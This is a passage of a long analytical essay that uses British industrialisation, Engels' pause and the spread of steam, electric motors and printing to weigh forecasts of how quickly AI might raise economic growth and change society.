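The British case shows that centuries of very slow growth can end, but not how likely another such change is. The ratio of Victorian growth to earlier growth is also very sensitive to small errors in the earlier rate, which is close to zero. Growth of 0.07% a year adds up to only 32% over four centuries, and the higher incomes of people who survived the Black Death could account for much of that. For the same Victorian growth rate, the increase was tenfold if the true earlier rate was 0.10% and 34-fold if it was 0.03%.

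Comparing accelerations by ratio can also put them in an odd order. Halperin gives rounded growth rates of 0.01% a year before industrialization, 0.1% from around 1750, 1% from around 1870, and 2% in modern times. The last increase is the largest in percentage points but the smallest as a ratio, because the growth rate only doubled.

British growth also rose slowly. The rise took about two centuries, from 1652 to 1850, with the growth rate doubling roughly every 51 years. At that pace, going from 2% to 20% would take about 170 years. Some measures rose faster. Gregory Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that growth in efficiency (output beyond what extra workers, land and equipment explain) went from near zero to nearly 1% a year within about 50 years of 1800. Even 50 years is much longer than the decade or two that many AI forecasts cover, so anyone who expects a tenfold rise by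 2040 needs another reason to expect so fast a change.

### Clancy's test

Clancy thinks the fifteenfold argument is overstated, and in July 2026 he tested it by asking how unusual fast growth would have looked when the Industrial Revolution began. He claims that single years with growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common then, and that years with growth at ten times the world's long-run average are much rarer today.

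A rough calculation shows why. Ten times 0.07% is 0.7%, which a decent harvest could produce. Suppose yearly growth followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, meaning that a typical year fell about that far from the average. With an average of 0.07%, growth would exceed 0.7% in about 42% of years. With an average of 2% and the same spread, 20% growth would be six standard deviations above average and would occur about once in a billion years. Real economies have more extreme years than a bell curve predicts, so the second figure is exaggerated, but even if it is wrong by a factor of a million, 20% growth would occur only about once in a thousand years.

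Clancy's first claim therefore depends heavily on the same tiny denominator as the argument he criticises. It still works as a reply to the point about incredulity, because a Briton in 1750 had lived through many years of 1% growth, though never a century of them, while nobody in a rich country today has comparable experience of 20% growth.

In the second part of the test, Clancy measures the Industrial Revolution in standard deviations instead of multiples. The idea is to divide the rise in the long-run rate by the typical year-to-year variation in growth:

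k = (new rate − old rate) / standard deviation of yearly growth then.

The rise was 0.95 percentage points. If the standard deviation was 4 points, for example, k would be about 0.24, so the whole Industrial Revolution would amount to a quarter of the normal difference between one year and another. An equally large change today would give

future rate = present rate + k × standard deviation of yearly growth now.

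Clancy arrives at growth of about 2.8% a year for frontier economies, the richest and most technologically advanced ones. That would be a big change by recent standards, though far less than a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Income would double every 25 years instead of every 35, and grow 16-fold over a century instead of sevenfold.

How large a rise the precedent supports depends almost entirely on what the forecaster holds constant:

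| What carries over from Britain | Growth today after an equal rise from 2% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio (14.6 times) | 29% a year | 2.7 years |
| The rise in percentage points (0.95) | 2.95% a year | 24 years |
| The rise in standard deviations (Clancy) | About 2.8% a year | 25 years |

### Harvests as a yardstick

The best reply to Clancy is that yearly variation is the wrong unit for measuring a change in the long-run growth rate. In a farming economy, much of that variation came from the weather. A good harvest raised output for a year, and an ordinary one brought it back down. These swings mostly cancelled out, while growth of 1% a year accumulates.

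Suppose each harvest puts output about 4% above or below its trend, regardless of the year before. Yearly growth compares two harvests, so its standard deviation is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. Average growth over 50 years also depends on only two harvests, the first and the last, but the difference between them is divided by 50, so its standard deviation is 5.7 / 50, or 0.11 points. Britain's rise of 0.95 points is therefore 0.17 standard deviations by the yearly measure and 8.4 by the 50-year one.

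Clancy's method also makes the forecast depend on how much medieval harvests varied with the weather. If harvests had been half as variable and nothing else had changed, the Industrial Revolution would have been twice as large in standard deviations. The same calculation would then add about 1.6 percentage points to modern growth instead of 0.8, for a total of 3.6%. Yet steadier harvests in medieval England would not seem to make faster growth from AI more plausible. Some economic historians also argue that economies became richer over the long run mainly because they shrank less often and less severely. If so, the transition itself reduced the variation that Clancy uses to measure it.

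This is a strong objection to 2.8% as a forecast, but it doesn't support a tenfold rise. A forecaster who switches to 50-year averages for the past must use them for the present too, and in the United States these have stayed close to 2%. If the 50-year averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a rise of 8.4 standard deviations adds 1.7 points and takes growth to 3.7%. The 0.2 is a guess, because the 150 years of steady American growth contain only three separate 50-year periods. Clancy's test is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the ratio than as an estimate of future growth.

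### Reasons that don't depend on the ratio

A better case for explosive growth rests on why growth rose in Britain and whether the same cause could operate again. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the takeoff plausibly came from technology that let producers substitute other inputs for land, which had always limited their output. This substitution would have been enough to produce the observed acceleration without any other improvement in productivity. AI could have a similar effect by replacing labour, though the essay concedes that current data are little help in judging how close this is.

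The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept the logic. In a textbook model, each added machine brings a smaller gain because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit weakens or disappears, and growth can explode. Moll and Imas still consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because too many other things would have to go right. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on the goods it made cheap instead of on personal services or scarce physical things. Firms would need buyers for the extra output and would have to invest enough to produce it. AI would also have to speed up research without causing cyber incidents that destroyed much of the value.

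Moll and Imas recommend starting with how much richer people might be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. People would be twice as rich after 15 years of 4.7% annual growth, and ten times as rich at 16.6%. At the late Victorian rate, people became only 16% richer in 15 years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Moll and Imas think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, and they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

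Even these sceptics' baseline, a rise in growth from 2% to between 4% and 5%, would add two or three times as many percentage points as the Industrial Revolution added to British growth. It would also happen much more quickly. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they start from. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found no decisive evidence of a transformation in its 12 indicators.

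### Engels' pause

A forecaster who predicts output correctly can still be decades wrong about when most people benefit. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels described growing industrial cities and factory owners getting rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period after him in *Engels’ pause* (2009). Allen found that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages, which allow for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. In the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

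Allen's yearly rates show when the gap opened and closed:

| Period | Growth of output per worker, % a year | Growth of real wages, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Compounded over 140 years, these rates multiply both output per worker and real wages by about 2.8, so comparing only the start and end hides the lag in wages. A man who worked from 1800 to 1830 would, on average, have had no rise in real wages. Wages had risen 12% by 1840, a gain that output per worker had made by about 1810.

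Many families moved to a town or took up factory work decades before the average worker was much better paid. Only 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801. According to census figures, about a third of the people of England and Wales lived in towns that year, and just over half did by 1851. Some workers did far worse than the average. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how mechanisation devastated Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day. New kinds of jobs, such as engineer and machine technician, did more to raise wages in the second half of the nineteenth century.

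Allen explains the pause through investment. New machinery raised the demand for capital, so the return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. In his model, savings come from property income, so higher profits paid for more factories and machines. Once there were enough of them, wages began to rise with output. He rejects the idea that surplus farm workers held wages down, because farming employed too few people and British wages were already high by international standards.

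Other historians blame the pause on bad luck and policy. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. After 1870, cheap American grain brought them down. Allen suspects that these events were incidental because his model can reproduce the pause without them. That is reasonable evidence that investment could have caused the pause, but it doesn't rule out that the Corn Laws contributed. The cause matters when using the pause as a benchmark, because a new technology that needs enormous investment might produce a similar delay, while a delay caused by wartime grain prices has no obvious reason to recur.

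### How far wages lagged

Historians dispute almost every number in this account. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with better output data and found a much smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real earnings. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose 15.9% and real earnings rose 11.6%. The gap then widened, but from 1770 to 1830 output per worker still grew only 1.7 times as much as earnings, compared with 3.8 times in Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840.

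The range of estimates for those 60 years is wide enough to change the story:

| Measure | Source of estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker | Crafts, with newer data | 38% |
| Real wages | Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages | Feinstein's wages with Allen's cost of living | 18% |
| Real wages | Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
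| Real wages | Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's wage estimates show no pause in wage growth. Clark also estimates slower output growth than Allen does, which would mean that workers gained the most from the Industrial Revolution. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds the higher wage estimates convincing. If they are right about wages and Crafts is right about output, output per worker rose two or three times as much as wages between 1780 and 1840, so the pause was real but milder than Allen's best-known figures imply.

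Crafts disagrees more sharply with Allen about whether owners gained at workers' expense. Labour's share of national income is

labour's share = (w / p) / (Y / L),

where w is the money wage, p is the price of what the country produces, and Y / L is output per worker. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought, because good yearly figures for p did not yet exist. The two prices moved differently. Cotton cloth, which Britain exported, became much cheaper, and between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44%.

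With the corrected prices, labour's share rises from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas by Allen's estimates it fell to 44.4%. Crafts still finds a large increase in profits' share, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but it came mostly out of landowners' share. Workers' pay kept up with the value of what they made, but it bought less than that value suggests, partly because foreign customers benefited from cheap British cloth.

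Economists such as Carl Benedikt Frey have used Allen's account to warn that AI might enrich owners for decades before workers gain. Crafts replies that anyone looking for a historical case of rapid automation greatly reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". His evidence on shares is better than Allen's because it uses the appropriate prices, but it is less reassuring about living standards, which depend on what workers can buy with their wages.

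Real wages are also only one measure of living standards. In a dispute about the whole world since 1500, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel use wages, adult male height and death rates to argue that the rise of capitalism caused a "dramatic deterioration" in welfare. Koyama (2026), in *More on Degrowth*, calls their article an effective polemic but not serious scholarship. Even if Sullivan and Hickel were right about the world as a whole, British factory workers could have fared differently.

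Britain's wage record looks better after accounting for population growth, which rose from about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820. Before industrialization, the population could grow by slightly under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than that limit allowed, and Crafts estimates that in earlier times the excess would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by 11.6%, to a level about 50% higher than they would have reached under the older pattern. If the workforce grew as fast as the population, total output doubled in those 50 years. Most of the early growth went into supporting more people, so a worker would have noticed very little of it when comparing his pay with his father's.

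## Measuring the delay between an invention and its social effects

British wages lagged decades behind output, and output had lagged even further behind the machines: Thomas Newcomen had built the first practical steam engine in 1712. As with the spread of Christianity, the length of the delay depends on which dates a forecaster picks. For a technology, four dates cover most of what people mean:

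1. First working version: someone puts the technology to practical use.
2. Wide adoption: about half of its likely users have it, or it does about half of the work it could do.
3. Reorganised work: most users have changed their buildings, jobs or routines to suit it.
4. Changed society: its effects appear in a measure that covers the whole population, such as income, religion or where people live.

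A technology brings about a transition only when it changes society. That change is harder to date than the invention, because historians can establish from a single record when a machine first ran but need an argument about causes to date a social effect. Comparing the years a new device takes to reach wide adoption with the years electricity took to raise productivity is misleading, because only the second period ends in a social effect.

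### Steam engines and the demand for horses

Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines. The newsletter Roots of Progress (2024) imagines an observer who saw it and predicted that engines would soon power factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. The observer would have been right about the direction of change, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives arrived after about a hundred years.

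The early steam engine suited few jobs. Its back-and-forth motion could work a pump but not turn a grindstone, so the best way to run a factory with it was to pump water upstream and let the water drive a wheel. It also burned so much coal that it was economical only where coal was cheap. James Watt's engines turned smoothly and used far less fuel, but they were still too heavy for a locomotive, which needed high-pressure steam.

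Steam overtook older sources of power later than its fame suggests. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a 1982 report, estimates that steam supplied 52% of the power for machinery in American factories in 1869, 157 years after Newcomen's engine, and water the other 48%. Steam must have overtaken water earlier in Britain, which industrialised before the United States and had fewer fast rivers. An old technology can also keep growing for decades while its share falls. American factories had slightly more water power in 1909 than in 1869, even though its share had fallen to 7%.

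The number of horses also grew as railways spread. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but increased the demand for them on short ones, because somebody still had to carry goods from the station to the farm or shop. The American census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and noted that railways tended to raise their value. Anyone who used horse numbers to measure the progress of mechanical power would have wrongly concluded that it was declining. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, and tractors began to spread widely only with the internal combustion engine in the early twentieth century.

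By 1851, most people in England and Wales lived in towns. If that shift marks a changed society, the change came 139 years after the first steam engine, and steam was only one of its causes.

### One large motor in place of one large engine

Electricity is the case economists cite most often, largely because Paul David compared it with computers in 1990. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, repeats these figures from David's article. According to an abstract, David's *Computer and Dynamo* draws an explicit parallel between the two machines for economists puzzled that rapid innovation was producing so little measured productivity.

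Devine's figures cover the whole change in factories. The last column comes from his index of output per hour worked:

| Year | Steam engines, % of factory power | Electric motors, % of factory power | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78 | Under 1 | 27% |
| 1899 | 81 | 5 | 15% |
| 1909 | 65 | 25 | 14% |
| 1919 | 39 | 53 | 12% |
| 1929 | 16 | 78 | 72% |

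Motors went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power while productivity growth slowed slightly. Then it took off.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why factories gained so little from their first electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building. The first factories to electrify kept the shafts and belts and only replaced the steam engine with electric motors. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, two motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One drove 1,200 looms and the other 500.

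Manufacturers next divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so the saving was at most 0.75% of total cost (a quarter of 3%).

The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Overhead cranes could run where the shafts had hung, and skylights could let in daylight. An engineer summarising manufacturers' reports in 1901 said that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

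These reports came from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, not a random sample. Damron (2025) provides better evidence in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, which uses data on individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Manufacturers that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't, but the effects on workers were mixed.

Engineers were recommending individual motors by 1904, but most factories waited until the 1920s, which is odd if the gains were so large. One reason is that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. Several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for motors by 1904, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and power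 companies supplied most of it only by 1919.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give more weight to old factories as a cause of the delay. A factory with working shafts and engines was still profitable, so its owner had little reason to scrap it. One shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its shafts in 1962. Cheaper electricity and the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design around the electric motor.

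Devine's percentages measure the capacity of engines and motors, not the work they did. Driving a group of machines with individual motors often took five to seven times the capacity of a single shared motor, since each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. If a factory ran half of its machines from one steam engine and half from individual motors with five times the engine's capacity per machine, it would count as 83% electric. Some of the rise from 53% to 78% therefore reflects the switch to individual motors, and electricity's share of the work was probably lower.

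The productivity surge had causes besides electrification. By the 1920s, mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to train workers and keep them. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. Still, David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a cause common to all of manufacturing, as electricity was. The 1920s are a well-supported date for when electrified factories began to raise productivity, but the whole 72% can't be credited to electric motors.

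### Presses, book prices and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg's press began work in Mainz around 1450. Over the next fifty years, printers set up in 205 European cities and the price of books fell by two thirds, according to Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*. Whether this counts as wide adoption depends on the comparison. The 205 cities were only 11% of those in Dittmar's table, but they included 60 of the 100 largest. Among cities with known populations, those with presses held 58% of the people, but most Europeans lived in the countryside.

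Dittmar compared cities that had a press by 1500 with otherwise similar cities that didn't. The two groups had grown at about the same rate before printing. Between 1500 and 1600 the printing cities grew 60% faster, which made them about 21% larger by 1600 than they would otherwise have been. Ports gained most. Dittmar attributes this to printers selling merchants what they needed to know, starting with a textbook of commercial arithmetic published in Treviso in 1478. An account of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494.

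Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to check whether printers had simply chosen cities that were about to boom. Few people knew how to cast type, and they spread outwards from Mainz, where they had learned, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Estimates that use only the differences in adoption explained by distance also show a large effect of printing on city growth.

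Economists have nevertheless found no sign that printing affected national productivity or income. Books were a tiny part of the economy, so printing could have helped cities grow without visibly changing national figures. Printing cities may also have grown at the expense of other places. More people died than were born in early modern cities, so they grew by drawing migrants away from elsewhere. When Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for 18% of city growth in the sixteenth century, he assumes that presses did not slow growth in cities without them. The city results are good evidence that printing changed where people prospered, but weaker evidence that it made Europe as a whole richer.

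### Printing, the Reformation and science

Writers often credit printing with much larger effects. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) lists the Reformation and the scientific method among printing's "secondary impacts". The timing of the Reformation, at least, fits this claim. Martin Luther published his theses against Church abuses in 1517, 67 years after Gutenberg's press, and by 1520 his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies.

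Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested the link between printing and the Reformation city by city, also using distance from Mainz. A city with a press by 1500 was 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The difference fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600, as printing reached more places and politics mattered more. These effects are very large, but the method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion solely through printing. Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where Luther lived and many cities largely governed themselves. Rubin controls for several such differences but can't rule out that cities near Mainz were more willing to break with Rome for other reasons.

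Printing alone was not enough to cause the Reformation. Italy had presses in 56 cities by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany, but stayed Catholic. Cologne, one of the first centres of German printing, also stayed Catholic. The Church adopted printing early and enthusiastically, and used it to produce the indulgences that Luther attacked. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose history of the book celebrates the press, still dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that it produced the Reformation. Robert Scribner stressed that most Germans could not read and heard the new ideas from preachers.

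Printing probably helped Luther's protest spread too fast for the authorities to contain, and the protest in turn changed what printers sold. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find in *Language, Knowledge and Growth* that printers turned from Latin to everyday languages immediately after the Reformation began. The share of titles in those languages rose from about 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600.

The case that printing helped science rests mainly on Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that scribes introduced new errors with every copy, while printing gave distant scholars the same text, tables and diagrams, so they could compare them with observations and send in corrections. Printing also let one reader consult many books and notice where they disagreed. Printers' workshops brought scholars together with craftsmen and merchants.

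Adrian Johns, her best-known critic, replied in 1998 that early printed books were often pirated and full of mistakes. Readers came to trust them only after printers, booksellers and learned societies had spent generations building reliable practices. Johns also pointed out that people kept copying books by hand for well over a century. A blogger at New Savanna objects that a printed page offers a reader nothing that a handwritten one doesn't, and credits decimal arithmetic with the change in thinking. This objection is weaker, because printed textbooks were one of the main ways merchants learned decimal arithmetic.

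Johns's argument bears on the timing of print's effects as much as on their cause. Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy 93 years after Gutenberg's press, in 1543, and Newton published the *Principia* 237 years after it, in 1687. If it took generations of further work to make books reliable, one would expect a long delay. But a longer delay also gave other causes more time to act.

East Asia is the best test of whether printing alone was enough to cause changes like those in Europe. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks long before 868, the date of the oldest surviving dated printed book. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Koreans printed with metal type by 1377. Neither country had anything like the Reformation or Europe's Scientific Revolution in the centuries that followed. Printing did have social effects in Song China, where it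 made the classics cheaper for the growing number of people studying for the civil-service examinations. This probably strengthened the existing order.

Several differences could explain the contrast. A Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters, so movable type saved much less work than it did with an alphabet, and in Korea the royal government controlled much of the casting of metal type. European printing was a competitive business. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* counts more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600, far too many for any one ruler to supervise. The Asian cases show that printing did not produce these upheavals everywhere it was used, but they don't show whether Europe could have had them without it.

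The three technologies compare as follows:

| | Steam | Electric motors in US factories | Printing in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working version | 1712 | 1883 | About 1450 |
| Wide adoption | After the 1760s in factories; half of US factory power by 1869 | Half of factory power by 1919 | Most large cities by 1500 |
| Reorganised work | Little change inside factories; transport from the early 1800s | 1920s | From about 1480, in commerce |
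| Changed society | Half of people in England and Wales in towns by 1851 | Productivity surge from 1919 | Reformation from 1517 (disputed) |
| Years from first version to changed society | 139 | 36 | 67 |
| Main sources | Roots of Progress, Devine | Devine, David and Wright | Dittmar, Rubin |

### What caused the delays

Steam and electricity were slow to change factories for different reasons. Factories needed no new layout for steam, as Devine notes, because an engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel. Steam was delayed because engines were weak, heavy and expensive to run for their first half-century. Electric motors were good enough for most factory work within about 20 years, and most of the remaining delay came from redesigning factories around them. Poor early versions and high costs tend to slow adoption, while the need to redesign whole systems delays the benefits after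 adoption. Slow adoption is easy to see in sales figures, but delayed benefits can go unnoticed, as they did in American factories in 1919.

Printing spread quickly partly because readers could use printed books just as they had used handwritten ones. The main bottleneck was skill, as type-casting remained close to a trade secret for nearly a century, until an Italian manual described it in 1540. A lack of skill also slowed the adoption of electric motors, and in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers, along with engineers to install them.

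Law could hinder or help the spread of a technology. In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval, but this failed to stop Luther. American power companies grew faster once state regulation largely freed them from town governments, because they could then build networks across whole regions. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the UN agency for patents and copyright, lists policy as one of four main influences on diffusion, along with the traits of the technology, the flow of information about it, and a country's capacity to absorb it.

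### Which delays have shortened

The best long-run evidence concerns how soon technologies reach different countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. They estimate an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention, and a 2008 version of the paper notes that this speed-up began long before digital technology.

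Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their results:

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
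| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the technologies, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later the technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. For inventions since 1990 the fall is 5.7% a year, which would halve the lag every 12 years. The slower rate is much better supported, because the faster one comes from three generations of mobile network, and each could use the previous one's masts, customers and companies. For these networks Fink and colleagues also count people within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Any recent invention can show only short lags, because countries that will adopt it late haven't done so yet.

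The starting date can matter even more. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, but firms were already selling electric cars in the 1890s. Counting from then would triple the lag to around 115 years.

Even so, the long decline is too large and too steady to be an artefact. News of an invention travels faster than it did, and a digital service can reach any country that already has the devices and networks to run it. Solar power and electric cars are exceptions, probably because people had to wait for costs to fall and then build factories, power lines and charging points. High costs and the need for a lot of new equipment can evidently still delay a technology by decades.

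*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) models when a technology reaches a country separately from how intensively people there use it. Using the same approach, Fink and colleagues find that developing countries use the average technology about 53% as intensively as rich ones. Among inventions from before 1990, newer ones reached poor countries sooner, but the gap in use between rich and poor countries was slightly wider. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that intensity of use doesn't follow a logistic curve. The amount of electricity each home uses, for example, has no fixed ceiling, so a 10-to-90 time can't be calculated for it.

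None of these figures measure how long people take to reorganise their work or how long a society takes to change. A rough check is how long productivity gains took to appear, which for factory motors was 36 years, from 1883 to 1919. Economists found no gains from computers until the mid-1990s, about 22 years after the 1973 date that Fink and colleagues use for the personal computer. This delay was about 40% shorter, while the average time to reach a country fell by about 70%, from 49 years for electricity to 14 for personal computers. Two technologies are too few to establish a rule, and the productivity dates are mostly American while the arrival times are worldwide. But forecasters go beyond the evidence if they assume that the delays after a technology arrives have shortened as much as the delays before it.

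## Deciding which past cases AI resembles

Past delays are a guide to AI only if AI spreads through an economy as steam and electricity did. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson frames the issue as whether AI is normal. People who say yes treat AI as a new technology, which societies absorb over decades. Others compare it to a new worker who finds a job within months, or to the start of a new growth mode, and some think nothing in human history resembles it. These comparisons overlap, and a forecaster can use one to estimate AI's pace and another to estimate its scale.

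### A new technology to absorb

Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, compares AI to the transitions to farming and industry in *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses that the "intelligence transition" will take decades. He expects it to match them in scale. He says economic growth ran at hundredths of a percent a year in the Stone Age, fractions of a percent in the farming age and single-digit percentages in the industrial age, so he considers sustained double-digit growth in the next age "not-crazy".

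The sequence of millennia, centuries and decades is easy to remember but imprecise. It rests on two earlier durations, each rounded to the nearest power of ten, and "decades" could mean 20 years or 90. The end date also depends on when the transition started. A 30-year transition would end in 2042 if it started in 2012, when the methods behind today's AI began to overtake other approaches, and in 2052 if it started with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

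Some of Crawford's evidence is also out of date. In October 2024 he pointed out that AI had little memory, hardly planned and was only starting to use tools such as a web browser. By early 2026 software engineers were giving agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) work that would have taken the engineers a weekend. Steam engines, by contrast, took half a century to get past their early weaknesses. If AI takes decades to change society, most of the delay will have to come from reorganising work, as it did with electricity.

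The economist Tyler Cowen expects this, though he is about as optimistic about the technology as the people who build it. His *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) argues that a large part of the American economy is governmental, subsidised or inefficient, and will be slow to adopt AI. He gives university faculty senates as an example. These slow sectors also tend to take up more of the economy over time, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

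To see how strong the effect can be, suppose people spend equal amounts on two sectors and always want the two products in the same proportion. AI raises productivity by 20% a year in only one sector. The economy grows by about 9% in the first year. After ten years the fast sector is six times as productive as at the start, but its product has become so cheap that it takes only 14% of spending, and growth has fallen to 2.4%. Total output can never more than double, however long the fast sector keeps improving. Real consumers would buy relatively more of the cheaper product, which would weaken the effect but not remove it.

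Cowen also argues that the people working alongside AI will limit its effects. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress would still be limited by how fast drugs are approved. In some kinds of work the worst performer determines the result, and he thinks the worst performer will soon be the human. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. Raising growth from 2% to 2.5% would make people about 16% richer after 30 years than they would otherwise be, but they wouldn't notice the difference from one year to the next.

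Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have given this view its most detailed form. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and claimed that its transformative effects would come "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*. *Lab vs. Life* remarks that before ChatGPT most people would have called such a forecast fast. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish four stages: the invention of a method (such as a language model), the development of products built on it (such as an AI code editor), their early adoption, and the later adaptation of work and habits. Better models speed up the first stage, but the speed of the last ones depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

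On this view, news about models is poor evidence about social change in either direction. Interest in the Princeton essay surged when the release of GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed many people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this strange, because one product should not change anyone's view of AI's whole trajectory. The guide also leaves open what AI will do to society in the next three to five years, which is honest but makes the view harder to test soon.

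*Industrialization/Computerization Analogies*, written soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, draws a comparison that implies a faster transition. It likens the computer to the steam engine and AI to the assembly line, which rearranged factories that already had power and machines. Much of the delay would then be over, since offices have had computers for decades. Its guess is still that AI will make workers more productive for 15 to 30 years before it can replace them.

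### A new worker, or a party of settlers

Several readers replied under Crawford's essay that he had chosen the wrong class. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, agreed that integrating a new technology takes decades, but argued that an economy can integrate educated, enterprising immigrants who already know the culture within years, months or even weeks. They need some training on the job, but they look for openings on their own, and nobody has to redesign a factory first. Another reader, quetzal_rainbow, explained why the comparison with AI might hold. In every earlier transition, people had to fit the technology into the economy, whereas a capable enough AI agent could do that work itself.

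The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen preferred a harsher comparison, to settlers in a gold rush, who could put up a town almost overnight and begin displacing the people who already lived there. A new economy replaced the local one, rather than the old inhabitants slowly becoming more productive. Branwen gave a small example from his own website, for which he had been looking into hiring artists to draw ornamental capital letters. That would probably have cost thousands of dollars and taken months of correspondence. Once image generators were good enough, he dropped the plan the same night.

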